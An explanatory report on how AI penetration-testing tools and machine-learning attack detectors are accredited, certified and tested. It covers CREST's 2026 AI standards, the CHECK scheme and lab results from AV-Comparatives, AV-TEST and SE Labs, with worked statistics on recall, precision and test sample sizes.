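# Testing AI penetration testers and machine-learning attack detectors: whether existing schemes suffice and what a test bed would need to show

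## What are these AI tools, and who tests security tools today?

AI security tools fall into two broad families. An AI penetration tester is a language model connected to hacking tools and control software. It plans and carries out an authorised break-in so that a system's owner can learn where the system is weak. A machine-learning detector helps defend a system by classifying files, network traffic or behaviour as malicious or harmless, using a model trained on examples. Both are in commercial use. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, a membership body that accredits security firms, reported that 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI. Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) wrote in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us about the Development of More Resilient AI* that trained classifiers were already replacing older methods of malware detection.

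A buyer who wants to know whether such a tool works has to rely on accreditation schemes, product certificates and comparative tests. Most of these were developed for human testers and conventional software, and people in the field disagree about how well they apply to AI tools.

### Inside a penetration test

In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. According to the UK government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a vulnerability assessment looks for potential weaknesses, whereas a penetration test attacks them and so shows how easy they are to exploit.

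Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which binds the firms that test British government systems, the work starts with a meeting between the customer's risk owners, its technical staff and a lead tester. They agree which machines are in scope, which threats matter, what kinds of test to run and how long the job needs. The firm also describes its tools, so that the customer knows they are safe and come from trusted sources. If the customer excludes a critical component, the testers have to assess it indirectly, for instance by checking its patch number against lists of known flaws.

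Then comes reconnaissance. The testers map the network, scan each machine for open ports (the numbered channels on which programs accept connections) and work out which program answers on each. Suppose that on a local council's network they find a forgotten file server running software with a published flaw. Exploitation means using that flaw to run their own commands on the server. From there they try to gain administrator rights, collect passwords and move to other machines, perhaps ending at the database that holds residents' records. NCSC calls this last stretch post-exploitation. (According to a footnote, NCSC based its definitions of these stages on the output of a language model, Perplexity's pplx-7b-online.)

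The customer pays for the report. NCSC expects the testers to confirm each vulnerability wherever they can, rate its risk in the customer's circumstances and recommend a fix. The testers also remove whatever they left on the customer's machines.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on how much of a penetration test a language model can do. Early systems such as PentestGPT only reasoned in text, so a person had to type the suggested commands and paste the results back. In later systems, the model proposes a command, control software runs it and returns the output, and the model picks the next step. Some developers split the work among several models. Others train a model by reinforcement learning on practice targets, where a program can check whether the break-in succeeded.

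An ordinary vulnerability scanner also automates reconnaissance, but it runs a fixed list of checks. An AI penetration tester chooses each step based on the result of the last, and can go on to exploit weaknesses and move between machines. The survey by He and colleagues lists phases from reconnaissance to reporting. It does not include scoping, so people still have to decide what the tool may touch and answer for what it does. The survey lists long, multi-stage attacks as an open problem, though Chapman reports in *Who decides when a cyber AI tool is safe to deploy?* that Anthropic's Mythos model was the first AI to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company.

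### Two ways to recognise an attack

Older antivirus software compares each new file against a list of signatures. An analyst creates a signature by taking a malicious file apart and extracting a fingerprint or a telltale run of bytes, and the vendor sends it to customers. A signature-based detector rarely raises a false alarm, and when it does, an engineer can see exactly why. But it misses zero-day files, which are malicious files that detectors have not seen before, because they have no entry on the list. An attacker can often make one by repackaging an old file.

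To build a machine-learning detector, developers collect many files labeled malicious or harmless and convert each one into numbers that describe features such as its size, the system functions it calls, and how random its contents look. They then train a model to turn those numbers into a score. The product scores each new file and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It can detect new malware that resembles known malicious files, but it can also flag harmless files that resemble them. Lowering the threshold increases both detections and false alarms.

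That description fits the endpoint, meaning a laptop, server or phone, where the detector can inspect a file before it runs or watch what the program does afterwards. A network detector has less information. It records which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed, often with the contents encrypted. Labelled examples of attacks are also scarcer there, so many tools learn a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. Begoli and colleagues describe one class of these tools, called user and entity behaviour analytics, which looks for unusual behaviour by people or machines. An accountant who downloads the whole customer database at three in the morning would trigger an alarm, but ordinary year-end work might trigger one too. This is presumably why Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security Topic Guide*, advises buyers to stress-test the threshold at which an anomaly triggers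 an alarm.

Vendors intend many of these learned models to complement rules. Customers often buy a product that combines the two, and a test of that product measures their combined performance.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring any tool requires a ground truth, a record of which attacks or weaknesses are present. Suppose a tester prepares 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and runs a detector on them, with these invented results.

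| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of real attacks that the detector finds, is 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, is 99/9,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90/189, or about 48%, so more than half the alarms are false despite the 1% false positive rate.

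Precision depends on the mix of files as well as on the detector, so a vendor could honestly quote very different figures for the same detector. If it scans 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files, it will raise 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 99%. On a network where 100 files in a million are malicious, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million files, a precision below 1%.

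For an AI penetration tester, recall is the share of a system's weaknesses that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported findings that are correct. Unless the evaluators plant a fixed number of decoys, the false positive rate has no obvious counterpart, because nobody can count the weaknesses a system does not have.

### Who vouches for security tools now

Four kinds of assurance are on offer, and each examines a different thing.

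Accreditation is an outside body's finding that a service provider meets set requirements for staff, process and governance. CREST groups its requirements under company procedures, personnel, approach to testing, and data security. Under CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, individual testers need not hold a CREST qualification, but assessors check whether the team has enough people with suitable knowledge. CHECK, the NCSC's own scheme for firms that test government departments, public bodies and critical national infrastructure, has stricter rules on people. A team leader needs security clearance and a principal-level title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulating body. NCSC lets firms run automated scanners but does not accept heavy reliance on them without enough interpretation. NCSC does not set a minimum share of weaknesses that a team must find. In July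 2026, CREST added requirements on the use of AI, which also apply to the provider.

Certification applies to a product. The main scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard whose newest edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). Evaluators work from a document called the security target, a set of claims that names the security functions to be evaluated. They may examine the design documents, the manuals and how the developer handles versions and bugs, according to *What gets evaluated?*, an overview from the standard's users' forum (CCUF). They may also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, add some of their own and try to break the product. How much of this they do depends on the assurance requirements in the security target.

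The introduction to the 2022 text of Common Criteria warns buyers that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used, and that a bad choice of either can produce "meaningless evaluation results". A detector could earn a certificate for how it controls administrators' access and protects its logs without anyone measuring how many attacks it catches.

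Comparative tests come closer to what a buyer wants to know. Laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and SE Labs in the UK expose several products to the same attacks and the same harmless activity, and score each one. Some tests give a pass or a fail. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, passed 11 of 14 products in the test it announced in *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation in the United States, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff imitate known attack groups using its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It publishes results for each product but does not rank the vendors. In the round that MITRE (2025) released in December 2025, eleven vendors faced imitations of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that exploits cloud accounts and deceives staff, and of Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group.

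Vendors choose which of these tests to enter. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, an SE Labs programme, while MITRE's evaluations face changes.

British financial regulators have used CBEST since 2014 to test whole organisations, both banks and the firms that run the markets' infrastructure. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participants, divides an assessment into four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. An accredited intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and writes scenarios, which accredited penetration testers carry out against the systems behind the firm's important services. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the defenders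 react as they would to a real intruder, and the testers can assess detection and response as well as weaknesses. The exercise also tests any machine-learning detector the firm uses, but only as part of a defence that includes analysts and procedures, and a handful of scenarios at one bank is too few to give a usable figure for the detector's recall.

### Where AI fits badly

Three properties of AI tools make them harder to test under these schemes. First, their outputs can vary between runs. If one AI penetration tester finds a given weakness in 60% of attempts and another finds it in 40%, a single attempt with each will put the weaker tool ahead 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and produce a tie 48% of the time. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and laboratories, addresses this in a draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*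 (2026). It recommends that testers repeat runs and report the spread of outcomes where variation affects the result. The draft covers products that protect AI agents from attack, but the same statistical reasoning applies to AI penetration testers. Trained file classifiers are less affected, because they normally give the same file the same score every time.

Models also change after the test. Many security tools send data to the vendor's cloud servers, and Begoli and colleagues point out that vendors can use that data to retrain their models. Laboratories have long tested tools whose signature lists change constantly, but a new signature changes the verdict only on files that match it. Retraining can change the verdict on any file, including files that the old model got right.

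AI tools also have learned behaviour that no specification lists. A developer can specify that a product must lock an account after five wrong passwords, and an evaluator can check it, but nobody can specify in the same way where a classifier separates malicious from harmless, because the numbers produced by training determine that boundary. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, includes neural networks' lack of transparency among the challenges for testers. The US Department of Defense (2025), in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, adds sensitivity to small changes in input and rapid reconfiguration, and concludes that such factors make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests.

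Human penetration testers share some of these traits. Two testers on the same network may well find different flaws, and no document lists everything a good tester knows. Accreditors examine testers' qualifications and procedures, and assume that a competent person stays competent from one job to the next. A developer may replace an AI tool's model next month, so someone would have to show by measurement that the tool is still competent.

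### Three answers

Some people hold that the existing schemes suffice, because a good test only needs to measure a product's results, not how it gets them. AMTSO took this view in earlier guidelines for products that protect smart devices. IoT Global Network reported that the guidelines recommend giving products the same rating for the same outcome, whether or not they use machine learning. The argument has force, because ransomware does a customer the same harm whichever kind of detector missed it.

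Others want to keep and extend the schemes. AMTSO's 2026 draft keeps the principle about outcomes but adds rules for AI. Under these rules, testers should document the model and its version, check before and after the test that each attack still works without the product, and report false positives separately from attack scores. CREST's new requirements similarly extend accreditation.

The most demanding way to test these tools is in a dedicated test bed, a controlled, instrumented environment where they run against realistic systems, users and attacks. Begoli and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States complained that no policy required AI-based defences to reach even a minimum level of effectiveness, and they proposed four phases of evaluation modelled on vaccine trials. In the first, experts would review a tool's design and run small tests. In the second, a laboratory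 would try it on a larger set of malicious and harmless software. The third would be a large trial in a near-copy of a working network, with threats statistically matched to those in circulation. The fourth would be monitored deployment, with the possibility of recall. The team had already helped to test commercial tools for the US Navy, and described one exercise that tested endpoint products on 100,000 files and another that ran hundreds of attack campaigns against a full network with simulated users.

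In 2021, Begoli and colleagues thought little of what the market offered, and grouped MITRE's evaluations with the consultancy Gartner's market research as information on pros and cons "without rigorous testing". MITRE has since put more weight on blocking attacks and on the quality of alerts. Begoli and colleagues run such tests for a living, so their experience is worth taking seriously, though their enthusiasm should be discounted a little. They concede that recalling a security product would be hard, since customers may be locked into contracts, and that no vetting can cover every way of fooling a model.

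The three positions closely agree that a tool should be judged more by what it achieves than by how its makers built it. They differ on how far a result holds beyond the files, the run and the model version that produced it.

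## Can accrediting a testing firm vouch for its AI?

Accreditation can assure a buyer that a competent person will supervise a firm's AI penetration tester and answer for its work, but the buyer still won't know what share of a system's weaknesses the AI will find. The CHECK standard doesn't require firms to measure this. CREST and one of its accredited firms have described CREST's new AI requirements, and neither mentions such a measurement. Accreditation has never provided this figure for human testers either, but their qualifications and track records are at least some evidence of skill, and an AI penetration tester has neither.

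### What the assessors examine

CREST has one set of requirements for every company it accredits and a further standard for each type of service, such as penetration testing or incident response. It emails these documents to anyone who fills in a short form. Assessors audit each applicant against the requirements and the relevant standards. According to DNV Cyber's *We are CREST accredited*, the audit covers a firm's operating procedures, testing approaches and security measures.

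NCSC supervises CHECK firms more closely. Under the NCSC standard, a firm must hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate of basic security, for the systems that store customers' results. It must name one person responsible for the whole service, a technical lead responsible for its technical quality, and a team leader responsible for each test. The technical lead checks every tester's application before NCSC sees it. The firm reports to NCSC each year, and its contracts must let it give NCSC a copy of any CHECK report. The firm must act on any criticism NCSC makes of a report.

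NCSC comes closest to judging results when it reads those reports. A report shows how well the testers handled the weaknesses they found, but not which weaknesses they missed. NCSC partly guards against missed weaknesses by requiring testers to look for all obvious vulnerabilities within the agreed scope and to try each mode of attack associated with an agreed threat. These requirements set a minimum for effort, but a diligent team can still miss a great deal.

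The November 2024 version of the CHECK standard has no rule on AI testers, though several of its general rules would constrain one. Only people registered with NCSC may form the test team, so an AI would presumably count as a tool, and the team leader would answer for what it did. The firm must consult the customer before adding a tool partway through a test. It must also keep sensitive data on the customer's network, except data that will form part of the report. A firm would find it hard to follow that last rule if its AI penetration tester sent the output of every command to a model on a vendor's servers, since the output may well include names, passwords or configuration files.

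UKAS and DAkkS, the national accreditation bodies of the UK and Germany, have also relied on existing rules. Their guidance, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), covers how the laboratories and certifiers they accredit may use AI in their own work but adds no requirements, whereas CREST decided to write new ones.

### CREST's rules for firms that use AI

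CREST made two additions to its standards on 28 July 2026. Domain 7, on responsible AI use, is required of all service providers, according to the launch announcement (Simpson, 2026). Annex B, on AI-enabled penetration testing, is optional, and a firm applies for it on top of ordinary accreditation. Kucinic describes both in detail in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* Kucinic is vice-president of operations at Packetlabs, a Canadian testing firm that holds the new accreditation.

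Domain 7 applies wherever a firm's use of AI is "material". CREST's broad definition covers AI that processes, generates or merely summarises a client's source code, credentials, logs, screenshots or evidence of vulnerabilities. The firm must maintain policies on approved uses, restrict unauthorised tools, set up oversight and ensure staff understand the limits of AI. A tester who pasted a client's log file into a personal chatbot account could therefore put the firm's accreditation at risk.

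Annex B covers six areas. In Kucinic's account, the firm must define where AI fits into its testing method and keep qualified testers responsible for the outcome. AI activity must stay within the scope the client authorised. The firm must control how and where AI tools process client data, and keep unsafe AI-generated attack code out of production systems. Qualified testers must decide whether each vulnerability is real and how exploitable and severe it is. An expert must review every AI-assisted report before it reaches the client. Annex B excludes fully autonomous offensive AI, so a firm cannot use this accreditation to vouch for an AI that breaks into systems unsupervised.

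Most of these rules exist to prevent harm and false claims, and do not test the AI's skill. The nine AI principles CREST published earlier in the year have a similar emphasis, with commitments on disclosure, record-keeping, boundaries, data, suppliers and what to do when an AI service fails. Firms that adopt them promise to maintain their AI tools so that the tools "remain reliable", but the principles include no measure of reliability.

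Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reported that ten firms had gained the new accreditation by early September: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They span seven countries, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. All ten were accredited within a little over five weeks of the launch. That does not necessarily mean the assessment was light, because more than 50 members had started the process by launch day, according to Simpson, and the annex adds to a standard that many of them already met.

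Kucinic writes that the 2026 standards changed how Packetlabs documents its practices, not how it performs assessments. If so, a client who hired the company in October got much the same test as one who hired it in June, along with better evidence of how the company controlled its AI. That evidence is useful, but it gives the October client no reason to expect the testers to find more vulnerabilities.

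CREST developed the requirements with a working group. *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* names the contributors, most of whom come from security and consulting firms. One is William Wright of Closed Door Security, which was later among the first ten firms to pass. Industry bodies commonly write standards this way because their members know the work. But firms have little reason to propose a measured test of their tools that some firms might fail.

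CREST's other new accreditation, Security Testing of AI, is easy to confuse with Annex B, but it covers firms that test their clients' AI systems, for instance by trying to trick a bank's chatbot into revealing account details. A firm could hold it without using any AI in its own work. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reported in August that assessors examine a provider's expertise, methods, tools and evidence, and that its tests should also cover the data sources, plugins and other systems connected to the model. According to Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, the first four accredited firms were Capture The Bug (founded in New Zealand), Cyberis Reply and CyberLab (both UK), and Swarmnetics (Singapore).

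### How much firms let AI do

CREST's much-quoted figure that 69% of penetration testing providers use AI, or about 43 firms, comes from a survey of 62 providers in 19 countries (Jones, 2026, *CREST Research*). Three-quarters of respondents had increased their use of AI over the past year, and 85% expected clients to ask about it.

"Using AI" can mean anything from tidying up a report to breaking into a server. In CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, the report on the same survey, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning and enumeration (listing the machines, accounts and services on a network). Only 9%, or five or six of the 62 firms, used autonomous, agent-based testing. Simpson (2026), announcing the results in March, described the respondents as CREST-accredited, so the survey is a poor guide to firms outside the scheme, including any that sell cheap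 automated tests, where autonomous testing may well be more common.

A second CREST study, in November 2026, looked at threat-led penetration testing, such as CBEST, in which testers imitate an organisation's likely attackers. According to *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026), the study drew on responses from 26 providers and on two roundtables, mostly about financial services. Of the 26 providers, 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI, and 65% expected it to support at least 40% of their threat-led testing tasks within a year.

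They were far more cautious about letting it act alone. None of the 11 providers of regulated tests that answered the question on execution authority allows AI to carry out testing autonomously, though one commercial provider does. The sample is small. If one regulated provider in five allowed autonomy, a random sample of 11 would still include none of them about 9% of the time (0.8^11). Providers who answer an industry body's questions may also be more careful than those who don't. But the answer is plausible, since these firms test live banking systems and a supervisor who loses control of the test could interrupt payments.

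Asked which uses of AI most clearly require a client's explicit approval, 92% of respondents chose sending client information to an outside AI service, and 62% chose autonomous testing actions. The other 38% may still think autonomous testing requires approval, because the question was only about the clearest cases. On the main risks in delivering a test, Pogorelec's article reports that 68% of respondents put scope and operational control in their top three, the same share as for client data.

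The accreditation rules do not yet deal specifically with AI in this kind of work. CBEST depends on accredited providers, and the Bank of England guide includes a section on CREST's accreditation process and certified individuals. But when CREST launched its AI standards in July, it listed requirements for AI in threat-led testing as "coming soon". A bank could ask its testers about Domain 7 and Annex B, but CREST wrote neither for an exercise that also tests how quickly the defenders react.

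### When the attacker has to wait for permission

Such an exercise tests whether unsuspecting defenders stop an intrusion in time. If an AI penetration tester has to pause for human approval before each step, the simulated attack runs more slowly than the real one would. Pogorelec reported CREST's warning that these delays could affect the assessment of detection and response.

Suppose an intruder needs ten steps to get from a first foothold to a bank's customer database, and an AI takes 12 minutes over each. A real attacker using the AI would reach the database in two hours. The first step sets off an alarm, but the bank's analysts need four hours to investigate it and cut off the affected machines, so they would be about two hours too late. In the test, a supervisor takes half an hour to approve each step before the AI may begin it, so the whole attack would take seven hours. The analysts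 stop it while the AI is waiting for permission to start the seventh step, and the bank wrongly concludes that its defences would stop a real attacker.

Delays can also make defenders look worse than they are. Some detectors raise an alarm when one account connects to many machines within an hour. If waiting for approvals spreads those connections over a day, the count may stay below the threshold. The bank would then appear to miss an attack it would have caught if the attack had run at full speed. Because delays can make defenders look either better or worse, simply marking the bank's result down would not correct the error.

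Real attacks seem to be speeding up. Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) found that attackers were using AI to cut their workflows from weeks to days. Sophos sells defences against such attackers, so it has an interest in making the threat sound urgent. If an attack takes days, a few half-hour pauses will matter mainly in its fastest stages, such as moving from one compromised machine to the next.

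CREST's study recommends that testers document changes to the testing conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions. A log of when the AI requested each action and when a person approved it would at least show how long the attack was paused. Subtracting that time would not fully correct the result, because the defenders kept working during the pauses. Testers could also get advance approval for whole classes of action, such as scanning any machine on a list, with the payment system always off limits. That would remove most of the delay, but the client would then rely on technical containment instead of a person's judgement.

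### What a reviewer can see

Most penetration tests are not threat-led, and speed matters less in them. The buyer mainly wants to know which weaknesses the system has. Annex B seems to meet this need by requiring qualified testers to validate what the AI finds, a rule Kucinic calls perhaps the most important in the annex.

Suppose a council network has 20 exploitable weaknesses. An AI penetration tester reports 15, of which ten are real and five are mistakes. An expert checks all 15 and deletes the five mistakes. Precision rises from 67% to 100%, but recall stays at 50% because deleting mistakes does not find the weaknesses the AI missed. The client receives a report with no errors and has no way to tell that ten weaknesses are missing.

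Validating the AI's findings is still worthwhile. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that an AI-generated report can look polished, carry a severity rating and include a plausible demonstration of the attack without proving that the flaw exists in the client's system. A council that spends a month fixing flaws that don't exist has less time for real ones. But a reviewer who reads only the AI's report is unlikely to find the flaws the AI missed.

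A supervisor can raise recall by looking further than the AI did. If the log of the AI's actions shows that it never touched a particular server, a competent tester will notice and examine that server. People can also search independently. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI-Augmented Pentesting* advertises a service in which autonomous agents built by the company XBOW do part of the work, while human testers pursue leads that the AI could not confirm and do their own testing of areas such as authorisation. Suppose those testers find 60% of the weaknesses on the council's network, regardless of which ones the AI found. The testers and the AI together would miss 20% (0.5 × 0.4), so recall would rise to 80%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because people and AI tools are likely to miss some of the same difficult flaws. The council would also be paying for a substantial human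 test.

So the result depends heavily on how much the people search on their own, and a buyer cannot learn that from the accreditation. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity warns that AI testing tools vary widely in quality, and that buyers cannot tell a thorough test from a shallow one until it is too late. The company has a motive for saying this, since it sells expert supervision, but it is right. A report listing ten confirmed weaknesses looks the same whether the network has 12 or 100.

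### Why CREST assesses the professional

CREST has reasons for putting the human tester at the centre. One participant at its February 2026 roundtable in Abu Dhabi said, "The AI guard rail is me." Jones reported that practitioners had trouble with uneven output, false confidence and results they could not explain, and argued that AI works best inside controlled processes with an accountable person signing off. Participants also worried about thin software wrapped around someone else's model, with poor records and unclear liability when it goes wrong. An assessor can check for all of this by examining a firm.

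There are other arguments for CREST's approach. A score for an AI model goes out of date when the firm replaces the model, whereas the lead tester will probably still be there. Nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in a client's live network, so nobody can calculate recall on an ordinary job, whether a person or an AI did the testing. CREST can also punish a firm. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, said in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) that the accreditation, unlike a voluntary pledge, ties into CREST's existing complaints and discipline processes.

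The argument works well when people do most of the testing. Packetlabs says 95% of its penetration testing is "manual-driven" (Kucinic, *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*). If that figure is roughly right, assessing the testers covers nearly everything that determines the result.

If a firm's AI carries out 4,000 actions overnight, a supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need 11 hours to review them, so the supervisor will approve actions in batches or look only at the findings. The signature on the report still establishes who is accountable for a failure, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have prevented one. The supervisor may be highly qualified to find weaknesses, but the AI did that work in this test.

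Discipline is also of limited help here, because a client cannot complain about a missed weakness it never learns of. If criminals exploit the weakness a year later, the client would have to show that it existed during the test and that a competent tester would have found it.

CREST's Annex B excludes fully autonomous attacks, so it mostly covers cases where CREST's argument holds. But there are many levels of autonomy between an AI that drafts reports and one that works entirely alone, and firms expect to give their AI more. CREST could keep a named person accountable at every level in between and also ask how the firm knows that its AI is competent. For example, the firm could run each new model version several times against a practice network with known weaknesses and show the assessors which ones the model missed. CREST's assessors already examine testing methods, so they could ask for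 these results then.

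## Do comparative product tests show how well machine learning detects attacks?

Commercial laboratories test defensive products by running them against known attacks and counting the misses. CREST does not require testing firms to undergo a comparable test. The laboratories' results are good evidence that the leading products stop nearly all common malware. They are much weaker evidence of how well machine learning detects attacks, because a laboratory scores the whole product, and the learned model may have contributed little to the score.

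### From a malicious link to a score

AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a typical test. The laboratory's crawler searches the web for malicious links, and its software opens each link simultaneously on identical Windows machines, one per product. Every product is freshly updated and can consult its vendor's cloud servers. If a product prompts the user for a decision, the laboratory always chooses "Allow". It then waits several minutes to give tools that watch behaviour time to react. The laboratory uses its own monitoring software, not the product's verdict, to determine whether the machine has been compromised. If malware got through only because of the "Allow" click, the product receives half credit.

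AV-Comparatives runs most of these attacks within minutes of finding them, which leaves vendors little time to write a signature. A second test uses malicious files between a few days and four weeks old. The product scans the files first, and the laboratory then runs any that the scan missed.

AV-TEST gives each product up to six points each for protection, performance and usability. Every two months it also runs a harder test with ten attack scenarios, five using ransomware and five using infostealers (programs that steal passwords and other data). In the March–April 2026 round, AV-TEST hid the attacks in scripts for AutoIt, a legitimate tool for automating Windows. SE Labs combines threats that circulate by email and on the web with targeted attacks that use well-established techniques, according to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

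MITRE tests products by imitating attack groups, carrying out one intrusion in many steps. At each step, its staff record whether the product detected the activity and how well the alert explained what had happened. They test blocking separately. MITRE gives no official ranking, so vendors can advertise whichever measure makes their product look best.

AV-Comparatives has a similar test for endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on each machine so that analysts can investigate it. *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) used a 14-step attack, with the products set to detect but not block. Otherwise, a product that blocked the second step would not have been tested on the remaining twelve.

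### When almost everyone gets full marks

The 2026 scores are very close. The table draws on AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026), SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) and AV-TEST's report on its ten scenarios.

| Test | Products | Protection results |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, 200 live attacks, March–April | 16 | 95.5% to 100%, with 15 products at 98% or above |
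| AV-Comparatives, 1,000 malicious files, March | 16 | 96% to 100% |
| AV-TEST, business products, July–August | 16 | All 16 scored six out of six |
| AV-TEST, ten attack scenarios, March–April | 17 | 15 scored full marks |
| SE Labs, enterprise products, April–June | 6 | 96% to 100%; all six won the top award |

When a test is easy for nearly every product, the scores bunch at the top and no longer separate the good products from the very good. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. AV-TEST named all 16 business products "Top product" in August. The only half-points it deducted were for performance (four products) and usability (one).

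Small differences between products that stop nearly every attack may be due to luck. In AV-Comparatives' live test, Bitdefender's product stopped all 200 attacks and CrowdStrike's stopped 197. If two equally good products miss three attacks between them, there is a one-in-four chance that the same product misses all three (2 × 0.5³). AV-Comparatives allows for this by treating products in the same cluster of results as equally effective unless they raise too many false alarms.

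A real difference of half a point would still matter to a buyer, because a product that stops 99% of attacks lets through twice as many as one that stops 99.5%. A laboratory would need about 4,700 attacks to have an 80% chance of telling those two apart at the usual 5% significance level. AV-Comparatives used 400 between March and June. The uncertainty is far greater with only ten scenarios. A product that stops three in four such attacks would get a perfect score about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

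The pass marks are also low compared with the scores. According to AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), a product needed at least 90% in both protection tests to win approval in July, and 15 of the 16 did. Sophos did not, but it had scored 98.0% and 96.6% in the spring, so it probably fell short on something other than protection.

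In AV-TEST's ten-scenario test, a business product from Net Protector detected all ten attacks but failed to stop two of them. In one, ransomware encrypted the machine's data, and in the other, an infostealer took the data it targeted. AV-TEST deducted 4.5 of the 35 points and certified the product, since the pass mark is 26.5. Partial credit makes sense if an analyst might respond to the alert, but the machine's owner would still have lost the data.

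SE Labs' overall rating also obscures some differences. Microsoft's product scored 96% for protection and 100% for handling legitimate software, but its total was 99%, so legitimate software must count for more than attacks.

AV-Comparatives designed its malware test to catch poor products, and a buyer can reasonably use it to rule some out. It tries to use malware that ordinary people are likely to meet, and says that it would expect any decent product to detect almost all the files. But a test of common attacks shows little about where good products fail. Harder attacks show more about this. SE Labs reports that, in its small-business test for April to June, only Kaspersky's product blocked every targeted attack. Oak Ridge, using a different mix of files, found much lower detection rates in commercial products. The live test also doesn't include anyone rewriting the malware after a product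 has blocked it, as a determined attacker would.

### False alarms and aggressive settings

The leading products differ more in how many false alarms they raise than in how many attacks they miss. None of the 16 products in AV-Comparatives' spring test raised a false alarm on common business software, but they differed widely on unusual and non-business programs. Bitdefender's product raised at most five false alarms on those programs, while Elastic's raised between 31 and 65.

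Elastic's product was also the only one to score 100% in both protection tests. Elastic had set the threshold of MalwareScore, the product's learned model for judging files, to "aggressive". A lower threshold would be expected to increase both detections and false alarms, but a single test cannot prove that this setting caused the false alarms. CrowdStrike chose "Extra Aggressive" settings, and its product fell in the middle band, with 16 to 30 false alarms.

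AV-Comparatives lets vendors configure their business products because a company's administrator would normally configure them too. Vendors must keep the same settings all year, so they cannot choose maximum protection for one test and maximum speed for the next. The scores still apply only to those settings, and AV-Comparatives warns that some business products come with all their protection switched off.

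### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Cisco, G Data, SenseOn and VIPRE all build on Bitdefender's detection engine and add protection features of their own. In the live test, Bitdefender's product scored 100%, VIPRE's 99%, Cisco's and G Data's 98.5%, and SenseOn's 95.5%. These five products span the whole range of scores in the test, so the settings and added features evidently matter a good deal.

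Some vendors turned off machine-learning components for the test. Bitdefender disabled HyperDetect and Cisco disabled its SPERO engine. Their products may well have used other learned models, but a buyer cannot tell from the scores how well HyperDetect or SPERO works.

A simple rule can also stop an attack before any model examines it. Cisco set its product to block "Newly Seen Domains", web addresses that have only recently appeared. Attackers often use new addresses, so this rule could stop many malicious links without analysing the files behind them. It would cause few false alarms in AV-Comparatives' test, which uses about 1,000 popular domains, because popular sites are rarely new. In everyday use, though, it could block an employee from opening a new supplier's website.

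Two products can get similar overall scores even when one's learned model is much better than the other's. In an invented example, each product faces 1,000 attacks, and lists of known files and addresses stop 950 of them in both cases. The learned model in the first product stops 45 of the remaining 50, and the model in the second stops 35. The products score 99.5% and 98.5%, but the models' recall on the attacks that reached them is 90% and 70%. If criminals write new malware for one particular company, the lists won't help, and the second product will miss three times as many attacks as the first.

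Testing the products offline does not isolate the model either, because a vendor's cloud may hold both its newest lists and its largest models. AV-Comparatives reports that some products detect only half as many files without their cloud connection, but that drop could come from losing the lists, the models or both. To separate them, a laboratory would have to switch off one component at a time, with the vendor's help.

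### Why AMTSO ignores the technology inside

AMTSO does not ask laboratories to separate the components, which fits its view that only the outcome for the user matters. It had already adopted guidelines for testing whole products in 2010, as Prince reported in *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products* (2010).

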